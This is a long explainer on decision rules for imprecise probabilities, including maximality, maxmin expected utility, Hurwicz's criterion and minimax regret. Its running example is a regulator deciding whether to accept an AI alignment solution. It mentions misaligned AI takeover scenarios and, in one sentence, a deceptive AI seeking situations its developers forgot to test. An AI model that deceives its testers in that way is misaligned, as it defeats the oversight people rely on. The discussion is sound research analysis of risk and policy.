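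These rules therefore avoid choosing a single probability, but someone still has to decide which probabilities belong in the set. If the set contains every expert's estimate, one estimate of 0.01 percent is enough to keep acceptance permissible, even if a thousand other experts say 50 percent. One estimate of 50 percent can likewise keep rejection permissible.

### An option that is never best

The rules give different verdicts when there are more options. Suppose there are two incompatible alignment methods, A and B, and exactly one of them works. Let *p* be the probability that A fails, which ranges from 30 to 70 percent across the set. Suppose also that conditions are so bad that waiting is worth only 45.

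| | A works, B fails | A fails, B works | Expected utility as *p* rises from 30 to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on A | 100 | 0 | Falls from 70 to 30 |
| Rely on B | 0 | 100 | Rises from 30 to 70 |
| Keep waiting | 45 | 45 | Stays at 45 |

Waiting beats A when *p* is above 55 percent and beats B when *p* is below 45 percent. Neither method beats waiting at every value of *p*, so maximality permits waiting. But whichever method is more likely to work is always worth at least 50, so waiting is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use an example of the same form to compare the rules.

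Levi thinks that people should choose an option only if it is best on at least one opinion they regard as permissible. He also objects that maximality ignores relevant information. If waiting were worth 55, it would be the best option for values of *p* between 45 and 55 percent, and E-admissibility would permit it. Maximality permits waiting whether it is worth 45 or 55.

The decision-maker could also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B. This has an expected utility of 50 whatever *p* is, so it beats waiting under every probability, and maximality then excludes waiting too. Walley thought it reasonable to assume such random choices are available, in which case the two rules agree. Levi thought they usually aren't, and a regulator seems unlikely to choose an alignment method by tossing a coin.

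E-admissibility permits waiting if A is the only alternative, or if B is, but not if both are available. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen counts this against the rule in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), arguing that a preference between two options should not depend on what other options are available. Levi accepts the result as a natural consequence of having no single ranking.

### Mogensen on cluelessness

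Mogensen uses maximality in an argument about charity. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it did as much good as saving a young child's life for every $757 to $3,197. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation therefore seems the clear choice for a donor who wants to do the most good.

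However, Mogensen argues that such a donor must count all the consequences, and that those in the distant future account for nearly all the difference in value between the two donations. Evidence about these distant consequences is poor. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may produce more inventions, but it may do more damage to the environment. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a tiny change could matter more than the lives the nets save directly.

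A reasonable donor's set of probabilities may therefore include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, maximality permits giving to either charity. Mogensen suspects that the same is true of attempts to improve the long-term future, including work on the dangers of AI, because there is little evidence that they achieve their aims.

The argument requires a wide enough set of probabilities, an assumption Mogensen supports by intuition and says he cannot prove. He claims only that nobody has a clearly better rule than maximality, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities. E-admissibility might still exclude Make-A-Wish if there were more charities to choose from. For example, if bed nets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning charity might do more good than Make-A-Wish.

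### DiGiovanni on unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reaches a broader conclusion from what he calls unawareness. Some consequences of an action have not occurred to anyone, and people can describe others only in rough terms such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover many very different futures. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
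2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

It follows that concern for everyone's good gives us no justification for preferring any action to any other.

DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. Suppose the research lowers the chance that a rogue AI permanently controls the future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a lasting, benevolent human future by 1 point. If the AI's future is worth 0.7 and the human future is worth 2, the research does good overall. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the research does harm. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence leaves both values open. In the running example, the dispute would be about the scores of 0 and 100 as well as *p*.

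Some critics reply that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out. According to DiGiovanni, discovering a new consequence should also change what we expect of the ones we haven't discovered, and nothing guarantees that the good and bad will still cancel out. Another critic points out that people face unknown consequences in everyday decisions and still choose sensibly. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success.

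The conclusion applies only to people who try to weigh all consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni accepts that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide a choice. A regulator whose job is to protect people alive today has a narrower task and may be able to form a narrower set of probabilities.

### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person never has an imprecise credence. Suppose your probability for rain tomorrow is the set of all values from 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance that you will be offered both.

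| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

Anyone with a single probability will take at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60 percent and B if it is above 40 percent. With the set, maximality and E-admissibility permit you to refuse A and then B, which leaves you with nothing when you could have had $5 for certain.

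The running example has a similar problem. Suppose a board with the narrow set plans to wait, which is worth 90. It then decides to accept, but cancels before deployment, by which point wasted effort has reduced the value of waiting to 88. Each step is permissible, since accepting could be worth anything from 85 to 99.99. But the board ends up with 88 instead of 90 in both states of the world.

Levi had already answered a similar worry raised by Walley. He argued that if you know both bets are coming, you should treat them as one decision, and refusing both is then clearly worse than taking both. If you don't know about B when you refuse A, you have made no mistake.

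Elga rejects a similar defence. In his example, Sally cares only about money and has just refused A. When she considers B, her beliefs and the possible payments are the same as if nobody had offered her A. Elga therefore thinks that refusing B is either rational in both situations or irrational in both. He also rejects the idea that refusing A should narrow Sally's set of probabilities, because her choice gives her no evidence about the weather.

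In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. They also note that, if Elga's argument worked, it would show that any two goods can be compared, which is hard to believe. DiGiovanni makes a related reply to arguments that incomplete preferences lead to guaranteed losses. Those arguments rest on the assumption that a person must judge each choice only by what lies ahead, which he finds less plausible than his own premises.

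Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument does not apply to one rule for sets, maxmin expected utility. The dispute continues. In July 2026, Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper online in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* and gave it as his reason for not worrying about unawareness.

Elga's argument has little force for a board that chooses only once between accepting and rejecting, because the argument is about sequences of choices. It matters more if the board can change course later. The board can then protect itself by adopting a plan and keeping to it, though Elga would ask why the plan should bind it.

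### Does maximality lose information?

Another objection is that maximality depends only on the ends of the set. Accepting is permissible if even one value of *p* in the set favours it, however implausible that value is. Sets from 0.01 to 10.1 percent and from 9.9 to 50 percent both leave the choice open, though they seem to favour opposite choices.

In *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?*, a commenter thinks that a forecaster who gives a range of 10 to 40 percent should have combined the analysis into one number or explained when each end applies. With no view on when each end applies, the commenter would use 25 percent. The reply is that this is an objection to imprecise credences, and that someone who really has such credences may still find maximality reasonable.

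Taking the middle of a set is not neutral, because the middle depends on the scale. The middle of the wide set is above the break-even probability when measured in percentage points but below it when measured in orders of magnitude, and the decision-maker adopted a set to avoid choosing between such scales. Elga makes a similar point about using the midpoint. If the evidence is too weak to support a precise probability, it is strange for it to support precise betting odds.

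This defence works only if the decision-maker has no view about which values are more plausible. Someone who finds 0.01 percent much less plausible than 5 percent has information that a plain set of values omits. They could represent it with several weightings of the values, and prefer an option only if it is better under all of them.

### Do these rules permit too much?

Readers of *Summary*, an online digest of Mogensen's paper, worried that maximality would leave people free to do almost anything. One gave the example of having children, which has good arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. A person's set would therefore probably include values that favour each choice. The same would be true of many public policies, because social science is so uncertain.

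The philosopher Richard Chappell found the result for charities so implausible that he rejected the assumptions behind it. He argued that if bed nets might be harmful overall, then a "For Malaria Foundation" that did the opposite might be just as good a cause, which he thinks is surely false. He would instead assign a probability to each of the candidate probabilities and take the weighted average. Mogensen agreed that something had probably gone wrong, and suspected that maximality gives too much influence to the probabilities on which bed nets do harm.

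DiGiovanni replies to this kind of objection that nobody can directly perceive which action has the better total consequences. Confidence about which action is better has to come from confidence about the consequences, which is missing. This argument is more convincing for effects over millions of years than for effects over the next decade, where people have some experience of what works.

This permissiveness is a practical problem in the AI case, because a company that wants to deploy and a regulator that wants to wait can both hold the wide set of probabilities, follow maximality and do what they already wanted to do. Seamus Bradley applied Levi's and Walley's rules to climate decisions in his doctoral thesis and called his conclusions "largely negative" because choosing under such severe uncertainty is inevitably difficult.

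### Choosing when the rule gives no verdict

Levi allows a decision-maker to use a second criterion to choose among the E-admissible options, such as picking the one whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the running example, this rule selects rejecting, which is worth 90, over accepting, which could be worth as little as 85 or 50. It doesn't select waiting in the example with methods A and B, because waiting is not E-admissible. Levi doesn't require this rule, and he regards it as expressing a person's values, not a belief that the worst will happen.

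The decision-maker could also look for evidence that narrows the set. A working method passes the earlier test 90 percent of the time and a failing one 50 percent, so one pass lowers the top of the narrow set from 15 to 8.9 percent, and the rules then require accepting. With the wide set, they require accepting only after four independent passes in a row. No number of passes will narrow a set that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and some kinds of evidence can make a set wider.

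A new option can sometimes help without agreement about *p*. Suppose a limited deployment is worth 97 if the solution works and 88 if it fails, because the developers would catch the failure early. With the wide set, its expected utility is never below 92.5, so it beats rejecting under every probability in the set. Full acceptance is still permissible, because it beats limited deployment when *p* is below about 3.3 percent. The dispute then moves to whether the developers would catch a failure in time.

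None of the three rules supports waiting by default when nothing breaks the deadlock, because they treat accepting and rejecting alike. Favouring the status quo requires an extra principle, such as the economist Truman Bewley's 1986 proposal that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability in their set.

Before deployment, Bewley's principle favours waiting with either set of probabilities. But suppose a company has already deployed the AI, and switching it off would be worth 90. The scores and probabilities are unchanged, but relying on the solution is now the status quo, so the principle favours leaving the AI on.

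Waiting is also an unusual status quo. Schervish and colleagues compare bets with "no bet", which is worth exactly 0 whatever happens. The value of waiting for a better alignment solution isn't fixed, because rivals may deploy and existing models may cause harm in the meantime. As one commenter on *Summary* put it, "no action is still an action". A better reason to favour waiting is that people can usually end a wait but cannot undo a catastrophe. Someone with a single value for *p* could give weight to that reason too, since it doesn't depend on having a set of probabilities.

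## Maximin and maxmin expected utility

When *p* could lie anywhere in the narrow or wide set, maximality and E-admissibility permit both accepting and rejecting. A decision-maker who needs a definite answer can judge each option by how badly it could go, using one of two rules. Maximin compares the options' worst outcomes and ignores probabilities. Maxmin expected utility compares their expected utilities, calculating each with the probability in the set that is worst for that option.

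| | Worst outcome | Lowest expected utility, narrow set | Lowest expected utility, wide set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 85 | 50 |
| Reject | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Both rules reject. Maximin would go on rejecting under almost any change to the numbers, while maxmin expected utility could easily switch.

### Worst outcome or worst probability

Abraham Wald developed maximin by treating a decision as a game. The decision-maker moves first, and an opponent who has seen the choice picks the state of the world that is worst for the decision-maker. Accepting scores 0, because the opponent picks "fails", while rejecting scores 90. Under maximin, the decision-maker therefore rejects whenever failure is possible and waiting is worth more than 0, even if waiting is worth only 1 and *p* is one in a trillion.

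Safety research can't change this verdict unless it makes failure impossible. Even if a lab cut *p* from 50 percent to 0.0001 percent, the worst outcome of accepting would still be 0.

Treating the world as an opponent makes most sense when the decision-maker faces a real opponent. A deceptive AI system might look for situations its developers forgot to test, so testers have good reason to search for the worst situation they can find. But choosing to rely on a sound alignment method doesn't make it flawed, although Wald's game would imply that it does.

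The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out maxmin expected utility in 1989. Accepting has its lowest expected utility at the highest value of *p* in the set, so the rule accepts only if:

100 × (1 − highest *p*) > *r*

If waiting is worth 90, the rule accepts only when the highest *p* is below 10 percent, so it rejects on both sets. It would accept on the narrow set if waiting were worth less than 85, and on the wide set if waiting were worth less than 50.

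The low end of the set has no effect, so a set from 14 to 15 percent gives the same verdict as the narrow set. An optimistic expert therefore has no influence, while a single pessimist can decide the matter. The dispute about *p* becomes one about which high estimates are credible enough to include. The rule gives the same answer as maximin if the set runs from 0 to 100 percent, and it is ordinary expected utility if the set contains just one value.

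### The urn and the coin

The usual argument for looking at the worst probability comes from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are each either blue or yellow. Suppose a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |

Maxmin expected utility ranks red above blue and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow", the pair of choices that no single probability can explain.

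The rule has to violate Savage's sure-thing principle to get this result. The bets on red and on blue both lose if the ball is yellow. Under Savage's principle, changing both bets to win on yellow should not affect the preference between them, but the preference reverses. Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt a weaker condition, which requires the preference between two options to be preserved only when both are mixed with a prize that is the same in every state.

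Their most distinctive axiom is uncertainty aversion. If you think two options are equally good, you should think that choosing between them at random is at least as good as either. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow, and you toss a fair coin to choose. Your chance of winning is then exactly one third, whatever the proportions of blue and yellow, because it is the average of their two chances, which always add up to two thirds. Someone maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution would see no gain in tossing the coin.

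The axiom affects the decision in the earlier example with two incompatible alignment methods, A and B. The lowest expected utility is 30 for relying on either method, 45 for waiting, and 50 for tossing a coin to choose between A and B. Maxmin expected utility therefore favours tossing a coin if one is available and waiting if not, although E-admissibility excludes waiting.

One objection is that the coin's benefit disappears once it lands. If the result is A, the decision-maker is about to rely on a method whose lowest expected utility is 30, and waiting looks better again. So the coin helps only someone who has committed to following the result.

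### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He did not think it was a good rule in general. He called it a rule of thumb for situations with three features:

1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
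3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls used the rule to argue for his principles of justice, which he imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society. He thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three features were present to the highest degree.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds and don't much care about the extra $50, B is the sensible choice. Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible, since otherwise anyone could block any policy by inventing a disaster.

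Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met Rawls's conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein remarks that the crops now look like a badly dated example, as does nuclear power, which the philosopher Jon Elster used in a similar argument. People can therefore be wrong in thinking that a technology meets the conditions, although two poor examples are little evidence about AI.

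Sunstein discusses AI directly. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable if the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn more. He defends maximin with qualifications and takes several objections to it seriously.

Economists objected to Rawls that only people with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, because anyone else would give up a little of the guaranteed minimum for a large enough gain. Sunstein replies that this assumes known probabilities. Turning down a fortune shows extreme risk aversion if the risk is known to be one in a million, but not necessarily if the risk is unknown. He accepts that the objection is stronger when the probability has known limits. If everyone agreed that *p* was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin would still reject. Maxmin expected utility would accept, because the expected utility of accepting would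 be at least 99.95, compared with 90 for rejecting, so the objection applies less to it.

Another objection is that maximin is trivial if Rawls's conditions hold. For example, people should obviously pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Real precautions usually cost much more, and Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

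He therefore suggests that regulators make a rough comparison without probabilities, asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's and how much they give up by avoiding the worse one. If a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, maximin would ban it, but a regulator who can easily absorb the loss should allow it. If the loss is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes more attractive. The comparison requires regulators to judge how much better or worse the outcomes are, which is difficult when one of them is extinction.

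Sunstein also asks regulators to consider the best case, which may be a miracle. Suppose powerful AI would end most disease, doubling the distance between catastrophe and the best outcome without making waiting any better. On a scale where the new best outcome is 100, the value of waiting falls from 90 to 45. Maxmin expected utility then accepts on both sets, because 85 and 50 are both more than 45. Maximin still rejects, since the best case doesn't affect it. The value of waiting would fall much less if people who waited could have the same miracle a few years later.

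Maximin can also use up resources that people need for other things. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other very bad hazards with probabilities as high as 90 percent. Removing even one of the possible catastrophes could leave nothing to spend on the other hazards.

### Do the conditions hold for an alignment solution?

An accepted solution that fails leads to catastrophe, so the condition about unacceptable outcomes is easy to meet. The other two are harder.

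Carpenter and colleagues support the condition about unknown probabilities because they think analysts cannot even list the large-scale harms that frontier AI might cause. The lawyer Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, rejects the idea of deep uncertainty as incoherent in practical policymaking. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that people have to choose anyway and that their choices imply probabilities. For example, someone may say that nobody can put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow, but if they still take the subway, they must think the chance is small.

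Sunstein answers that we can work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices as well, and that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds.

Someone who doesn't know the exact probability may still know something about it. Sunstein calls this "bounded uncertainty" and thinks it is much more common than complete ignorance. Anyone who can defend the narrow set is in this position, so they have a reason to use maxmin expected utility and would throw away information by using maximin.

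Rawls's condition that the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum is the most disputed, and whether it holds depends on the waiting value. When that value is 99.99, as it is for someone who cares about a very long future and thinks delay loses almost nothing, the condition clearly holds. But expected utility then also rejects the solution whenever *p* is above the break-even probability of 0.01 percent. At 2.9, Bostrom's figure for existing people who would otherwise never have superintelligence, nearly everything of value lies above the guaranteed minimum, so Rawls would not recommend maximin. His conditions therefore tend to support maximin in cases where expected utility would reject the solution anyway unless *p* is tiny.

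At 90, the answer is less clear. On Bostrom's figures, this means a wait of about four years and four months, and roughly 60 million people die worldwide each year. If a working system would prevent even a modest share of those deaths, a regulator could hardly claim to care very little about the gains. Someone who expects the medical benefits to arrive slowly whatever happens could reasonably disagree.

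### Unreliable estimates and the case for precaution

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability from the record of similar events, as insurers do for car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to AI causing extinction. A forecaster can also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. Forecasters therefore have only personal judgment to rely on. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

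A good track record on other questions wouldn't show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to detect that this person was worse than one who always reports the true probability. Such a forecaster could exaggerate the probability of rare catastrophes by a factor of thousands without being detected.

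They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They argue partly that a state cannot legitimately limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies. On this view, a company's board could reject an alignment solution because of its own estimate of *p*, but a regulator would need a better reason to force it to.

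In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replied two months later that regulators have long acted on risks they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He thinks that when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, regulators should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also defends the risk estimates, arguing that people can judge the chance of building superhuman AI from AI's progress so far, the chance of misalignment from systems that have already misbehaved, and the chance of extinction from what happened to species that met more capable ones, then multiply the three.

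Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or higher. If he means the 2023 survey of AI researchers, his description fits only one of its four questions, because the median answer to the other three was 5 percent.

The two sides disagree less about probabilities than they seem to. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the estimates, Rawls's condition about unknown probabilities is met, and that is a reason to consider maximin. One reader of their essay argued that someone who thinks the forecasts are unreliable should also be unsure that restricting AI would increase the danger. Tokson needs at least a rough probability to tell a nontrivial risk from a trivial one, and he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its costs seem likely to exceed its benefits.

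Strict maximin also doesn't support California's SB 1047, the bill that Tokson defends. The bill, which the state's governor later vetoed, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. These requirements might have made a catastrophe less likely but would not have ruled it out, so the worst outcome was the same with or without them. Maxmin expected utility can favour such requirements, because they can lower the highest credible probability of catastrophe.

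In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended their doubts to the consequences of policy. They argued that keeping powerful AI in a few hands could increase catastrophic risk, because a flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it. They preferred resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, and measures such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, which would help whichever view of AI is right.

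They have since become less opposed to precaution. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that governments may sometimes restrict a technology before it does harm, but want a stronger justification when less restrictive measures are available. They also argue that restrictions on leading AI companies gain only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They count alignment as one defence among several and want resilience to become central.

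Others have defended probabilities or looked for a position between precaution and leaving AI to the market. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts make people accountable and can be used alongside scenarios. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (LawAI, 2026) argues that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, but notes that safety and innovation only sometimes conflict.

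Rawls's argument depends on a minimum the chooser can be sure of. If openly available models are only months behind, a regulator who rejects a solution may be unable to guarantee 90 or anything close to it.

### When waiting is dangerous too

Suppose that a rival may deploy a less safe system during the wait and that accepting now would prevent this. Let *q* be the chance that waiting ends in catastrophe. Rejecting is then worth 90 × (1 − *q*).

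Maximin now ties, because both options can end in catastrophe. A common tie-breaker compares the next-worst outcomes. Accepting leads to either 0 or 100 and rejecting to either 0 or 90, so the tie-breaker favours accepting. Maximin previously favoured rejecting whenever waiting was worth anything at all, and adding one possibility, however unlikely, has reversed the choice.

Maxmin expected utility depends on how large *q* might be. If it could reach 30 percent, rejecting guarantees an expected utility of only 63.

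| | Highest chance of catastrophe | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, narrow set | 15% | 85 |
| Accept, wide set | 50% | 50 |
| Reject | 30% | 63 |

The rule accepts on the narrow set, where accepting requires *q* to be at least about 5.6 percent, and rejects on the wide set, where it requires about 44 percent. A dispute about rivals can therefore matter as much as a dispute about the solution itself.

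Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for extreme risks partly because he thinks it gives no clear answer in practice. In this case, for example, a regulator could describe either option as the precaution. Sunstein similarly warns that removing one worst case can create new risks of unknown size.

Maxmin expected utility also does not account for how the two dangers are related. Suppose alignment is either hard for everyone or easy for everyone, so that *q* is always twice *p*. Accepting is then better at every value in the narrow set. Suppose instead that *q* is 30 percent minus twice *p*, perhaps because a rival rushes ahead only when alignment looks easy. At the top of the set, *p* is 15 percent and *q* is zero, so rejecting is better, by 90 to 85. Maxmin expected utility compares about 85 with 63 in both situations because it uses each option's worst probability separately.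 A rule based on regret can distinguish the two situations because it compares the options under the same probability.

### Is extinction the worst outcome?

The running example gives catastrophe the lowest score, 0. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction. For example, most people might be enslaved to a small oligarchy for a billion years.

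Maximin has a serious problem here because, taken literally, it recommends guaranteeing extinction when survival could lead to something worse. If extinction scores 0 and lasting misery scores −100, an option that guarantees extinction has a worst outcome of 0. Any option that lets humanity survive could lead to lasting misery, so its worst outcome is −100.

Pettigrew shows that a much milder aversion to bad outcomes can lead to the same conclusion, even when all the probabilities are known. In his model, a donor can support a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or one that makes it slightly more likely. The probability of a long happy future is 1 in 100,000, and that of a long miserable one is 1 in 10 million. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good, and most of the remaining probability goes to futures that matter far less either way. Expected utility favours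 the first charity, because reducing the risk of extinction adds a hundred times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one.

He then applies a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes. The rule raises the chance of getting at least a certain amount to a power *k*. If *k* is 1, this is expected utility, and higher values mean more risk aversion. Pettigrew uses 1.5, which fits someone who would accept 35 units of some good for certain in place of a 50 percent chance of 100. In his model, the miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one, but this value of *k* gives it nearly five times the weight. The rule therefore favours the charity that makes extinction more likely.

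Pettigrew does not recommend acting on this. He says many will take it as a reason to reject the underlying view of what makes a future good, and he remains agnostic. The result also depends on his assumptions. The same risk aversion would favour preventing extinction if the miserable future had a chance of 1 in 10 billion, or if one held that art, science and other achievements make the happy future several times better than the miserable one is bad.

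The same degree of risk aversion has a modest effect in the accept-or-reject table. Accepting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*)^1.5, so the break-even probability falls from 10 percent to about 6.8 percent. A regulator who is sure that *p* is 8 percent would reject because of risk aversion alone.

Pettigrew also argues that choices that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to those who are more averse to risk. He imagines a climber who is roped to seven others and must decide for the whole group whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the climber should turn back. The extra weight has limits, since he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even when a cautious minority objects. Whoever accepts an alignment solution is choosing for everyone, so this argument is a reason for them to be more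 cautious than their own attitude to risk would make them.

Even if the solution works, the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction can also make accepting look worse. The solution makes an AI pursue its developers' goals, and the developers might use the AI to rule everyone else. Waiting carries the same risk, because a rival might build such an AI first. Maximin then compares how bad the two tyrannies could be, regardless of which is more likely.

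### Less pessimistic rules

In 1951, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes and picks the option with the highest score. The worst outcome gets a weight *α* between 0 and 1, and the best gets 1 − *α*. Setting *α* to 1 gives maximin. With the outcomes in the original table, *α* plays the same role as *p* in the expected-utility calculation. Accepting scores 100 × (1 − *α*), so the rule accepts if *α* is below 0.1.

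Later economists applied the same idea to the highest and lowest expected utilities across a set of probabilities. On the narrow set, accepting scores:

85*α* + 99.99(1 − *α*)

On the narrow set, this is more than 90 if *α* is below about 0.67. On the wide set, *α* must be below about 0.2. A person who gives equal weight to the best and worst cases therefore accepts on the narrow set and rejects on the wide one. They choose as if *p* were the midpoint of the set, 7.5 or 25 percent, the same figures the uniform prior gave earlier. For a table with two outcomes, setting *α* amounts to choosing a single probability.

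Hurwicz also showed that any rule without probabilities that meets a few plausible conditions must depend only on each option's best and worst cases. Pettigrew explains the result in a 2020 blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*. Suppose the ranking of two options doesn't depend on which state brings which score, or on whether we merge states that neither option distinguishes between. Now compare an option that scores 0, 0 and 100 in three states with one that scores 100, 100 and 0. If we merge the first two states, the first option scores 0 and 100 and the second scores 100 and 0. These are equally good, so the original options must be too. We can also rearrange the second option's scores as 0, 100 and 100. It is then at least as good as the first option in every state and better in one, but the rule still ranks them equally.

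This would be a bad result for AI safety. Suppose an alignment solution can fail in two ways, and free monitoring software would completely prevent one of them. The worst case is still 0 and the best case is still 100, so both maximin and Hurwicz's original rule give the solution the same score with or without the software. One reader of the blog post observed that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases between the worst and the best.

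Another approach, smooth ambiguity aversion, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives weights to the possible values of *p* but penalises options whose expected utility varies a lot between them. Suppose a decision-maker gives 80 percent weight to an expert who says that *p* is 1 percent and 20 percent to one who says 40 percent. The expected utility of accepting is 99 if the first expert is right and 60 if the second is. The weighted average is 91.2, so a decision-maker who maximises expected utility accepts. One who is averse to ambiguity can penalise the variation by taking the weighted average of the logarithms of 99 and 60 and converting it back. The result is 89.6, which is less than the utility of rejecting, so this decision-maker rejects.

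If the pessimist's weight falls to 10 percent, the score rises to 94.2 and the decision-maker accepts. Maxmin expected utility would reject in both cases, because the pessimist is still in the set. The smooth rule therefore makes better use of information about which experts are more credible. But it needs weights, which people who hold a set of probabilities usually decline to give. The decision-maker must also choose how strong the penalty is. A logarithmic penalty, unlike a gentler one, rules out accepting whenever an expert who is certain of failure gets any weight.

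The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a model that the decision-maker trusts most and ask how badly things could go if it is wrong. They consider every alternative probability, but add a penalty that makes alternatives count for less the further they are from the trusted model. An option's score is the lowest value of:

expected utility under the alternative + *θ* × distance from the trusted model

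The distance is relative entropy, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. A large *θ* penalizes distant alternatives heavily, so the rule comes close to expected utility. When *θ* is very small, the penalty almost disappears and the rule comes close to maximin.

Suppose the trusted model puts *p* at 5 percent. With *θ* at 100, the alternative that most lowers the score of accepting puts *p* at about 12.5 percent, and accepting scores 91.8 after the penalty, which is above 90. With *θ* at 50, that alternative puts *p* at 28 percent, and accepting scores 86.1, which is below 90. The decision changes when *θ* is about 73.

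Hansen and Sargent suggest setting *θ* by how easily the available data could distinguish the trusted model from the alternatives. A rival model that would have produced noticeably different data is less of a concern. This works for an economy with decades of statistics but helps much less with an alignment solution, because the rival models may predict the same test results.

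## Minimax regret

Unlike maxmin expected utility, minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same state of the world. An option's regret is its shortfall from that best option. If the solution works, the best available score is 100 and rejecting scores 90, so rejecting has a regret of 10. If it fails, the best available score is 90 and accepting scores 0, so accepting has a regret of 90.

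| | Regret if the solution works | Regret if it fails | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Reject | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is to reject the solution. Savage proposed the rule in 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected utility.

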